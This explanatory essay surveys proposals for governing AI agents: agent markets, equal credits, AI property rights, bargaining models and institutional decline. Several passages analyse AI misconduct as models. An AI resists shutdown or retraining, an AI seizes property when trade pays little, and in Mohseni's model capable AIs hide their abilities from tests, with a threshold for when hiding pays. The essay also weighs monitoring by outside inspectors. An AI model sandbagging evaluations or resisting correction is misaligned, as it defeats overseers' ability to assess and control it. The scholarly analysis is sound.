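Regulators could set rules for the markets agents trade in, instead of punishing agents one by one. Tomašev and colleagues call a set of linked digital markets for AI agents a sandbox economy, and describe it as more permeable the more it and the human economy affect each other. They expect a large and very permeable one to develop by accident unless people design something else.

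A less permeable market would limit the damage from a crash. During the "flash crash" of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh. If agents traded in their own currency and regulators controlled its exchange for dollars, a similar crash might not affect people's savings. But a completely sealed market would be useless to people, and no single company or country can decide how permeable the whole system is.

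Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose two people get 100 credits each. One is in a hurry and has her agent pay 60 for a place in a fast queue and 40 for computing time. The other can wait, so his agent spends all 100 on computing time. If neither would prefer what the other got, the result passes what Dworkin called the envy test. People would keep their purchasing power in such a market however little they earned outside it.

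Someone could cheat by inventing people and collecting their credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan or vouching by other verified people. Selling credits for dollars would bring back inequality, since rich people and AI-run companies could buy them up.

Equal credits also don't give people equal agents. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether people have access to an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Someone with a thousand agents can try many ways of doing a task at once, and many tasks would take place outside the auction. Sharp and colleagues think agents could instead reduce inequality if everyone had good ones, for instance by filling in the forms that keep poor people from claiming benefits.

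Rules about who may trade might do the most for people who have lost their purchasing power. Tomašev and colleagues propose credentials that regulators could revoke, and mention laws against trading with unregistered agents. A boycott by people with little money would barely reduce a machine's sales, but under such laws a machine that lost its credentials would lose all its lawful trade, because its machine customers would have to stop buying from it too.

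### Rights as a reason for peace

Banning AIs from owning property gives an AI system with its own goals little to lose by breaking the law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for letting AIs own property and make contracts. When the law treats an AI as property, people can shut it down or retrain it whenever they like, so it has a reason to resist before they do. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to shut it down sooner. Salib and Goldstein think a promise not to harm AIs would do little by itself to end this cycle. Property and contract rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, and each would lose the gains from future trade if it attacked the other.

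Suppose an AI system earns $10 million a year by trading with people and discounts the future at 5%. The trade is worth $200 million to it, so it wouldn't give up the trade to seize property worth $150 million. But if the trade brought in only $2 million a year, it would be worth $40 million, and seizing the property would pay. Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops needing people, so the rights would protect people least when people were weakest. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs from their argument because such systems might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

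Property rights for machines could also speed the shift of wealth to them, since an AI that is allowed to keep its earnings can save more than people do. Korinek listed the absence of such rights among the conditions that could keep human incomes from collapsing.

Rights and taxes could be part of the same deal. In the example above, a 1% tax on machine wealth would keep humans at a fifth of the total and leave machines with 99% of what they owned each year. Machines would have something to lose from a conflict, and people would share in the growth of machine wealth. This would work only if machines expected people to respect their property rights and people were able to collect the tax.

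### Terms that last

People who expect machines to break such a deal later might refuse to let them become powerful. In Mohseni's two-period model, humans can halt the move to more capable and independent AI after the first period and keep the existing agreement. If they don't, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position.

Suppose people now get 30 units of output and the AI gets 70. More capable AI would raise output to 1,000, but it would need people so little that they would get only 10. People who foresee this will halt its development. Both sides lose, since people could have had 100 units and the AI 900. If the AI could bind itself to giving people 100 units, they would let development continue. An AI that cared enough about people could also avoid the halt without a promise.

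The size of the promise depends on when the two sides make it. People can refuse anything below 30 while they can still halt, but they may have to accept 10 once the AI no longer needs them. Mohseni therefore recommends fixing the terms early, although any mechanism for doing so has to bind an AI that may later outwit the enforcers.

The model treats humanity as a single party that can decide to stop. In practice, a company or country that halted alone might lose its customers to a rival, so people could have much less power to refuse than they have in the model. They also need to know when to refuse. In Mohseni's model, capable AIs hide their abilities if they would lose less by hiding them than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance that tests miss the deception. If continuing is worth 100 units and tests catch 30% of such cases, AIs hide their abilities whenever they would lose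 less than 70 units by doing so. Mohseni therefore advises against a rule that halts AI based on capability alone.

### Who enforces them later?

In another 2026 paper, Perrier restates the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics for economies with very capable AI and finds that prices and transfers aren't enough. The original theorem holds that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome it wants by redistributing wealth and then leaving markets alone. It gives economists a standard reason to think a fair division of money is most of what people need.

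Money can't replace some rights. If a good outcome depends on people being able to overrule an AI system, paying them for the loss of that power won't produce the same outcome, so somebody has to protect the power itself. People also need protection from manipulation between receiving money and spending it, because a government could send everyone a generous dividend and a persuasive AI service could then change what they wanted to buy. Finally, the authorities have to be able to tell real compliance from behaviour that only looks like it. Perrier shows that the usual proof of the theorem needs these conditions, but leaves open whether another proof could do without them.

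Human institutions may lose the ability to keep this demand alive before anyone formally takes that ability away. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments will keep moving money and experts from slow problems to visible emergencies. For example, an economist who studies long-term risks eventually leaves a department that keeps interrupting her work. Officials then rely more on AI, which leaves fewer people able to challenge its decisions.

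In Sahoo's simulation, this human capacity falls too low to recover after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions delay that to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These dates depend on his model's settings, so they aren't forecasts. Still, a right to appeal is of little use if nobody understands the decision well enough to write the appeal.

He proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term harm, so that politicians could change those budgets only with a supermajority. People would also have to make some important decisions themselves, even when AI could make them faster, so that they don't lose the ability. Both measures deliberately waste some resources, and a country that adopted them might fall behind one that didn't.

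Alaska's history gives some support to the constitutional part, since the protected principal survived while the unprotected dividend shrank. But Sahoo also warns against locking in today's values, because later generations may see moral problems that people now overlook. Some terms would stay useful longer than others. In Alaska, a promise of $1,000 a year lost most of its value within a lifetime, while a fixed share of output would have grown with the economy.

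Even if the share is well chosen, someone has to collect it. Mohseni recommends drawing the monitors from outside the AI population they watch, and Sahoo's protected budgets could pay for human inspectors. The inspectors would need tools to examine systems more capable than themselves, and they would probably have to use AI for some of the work.
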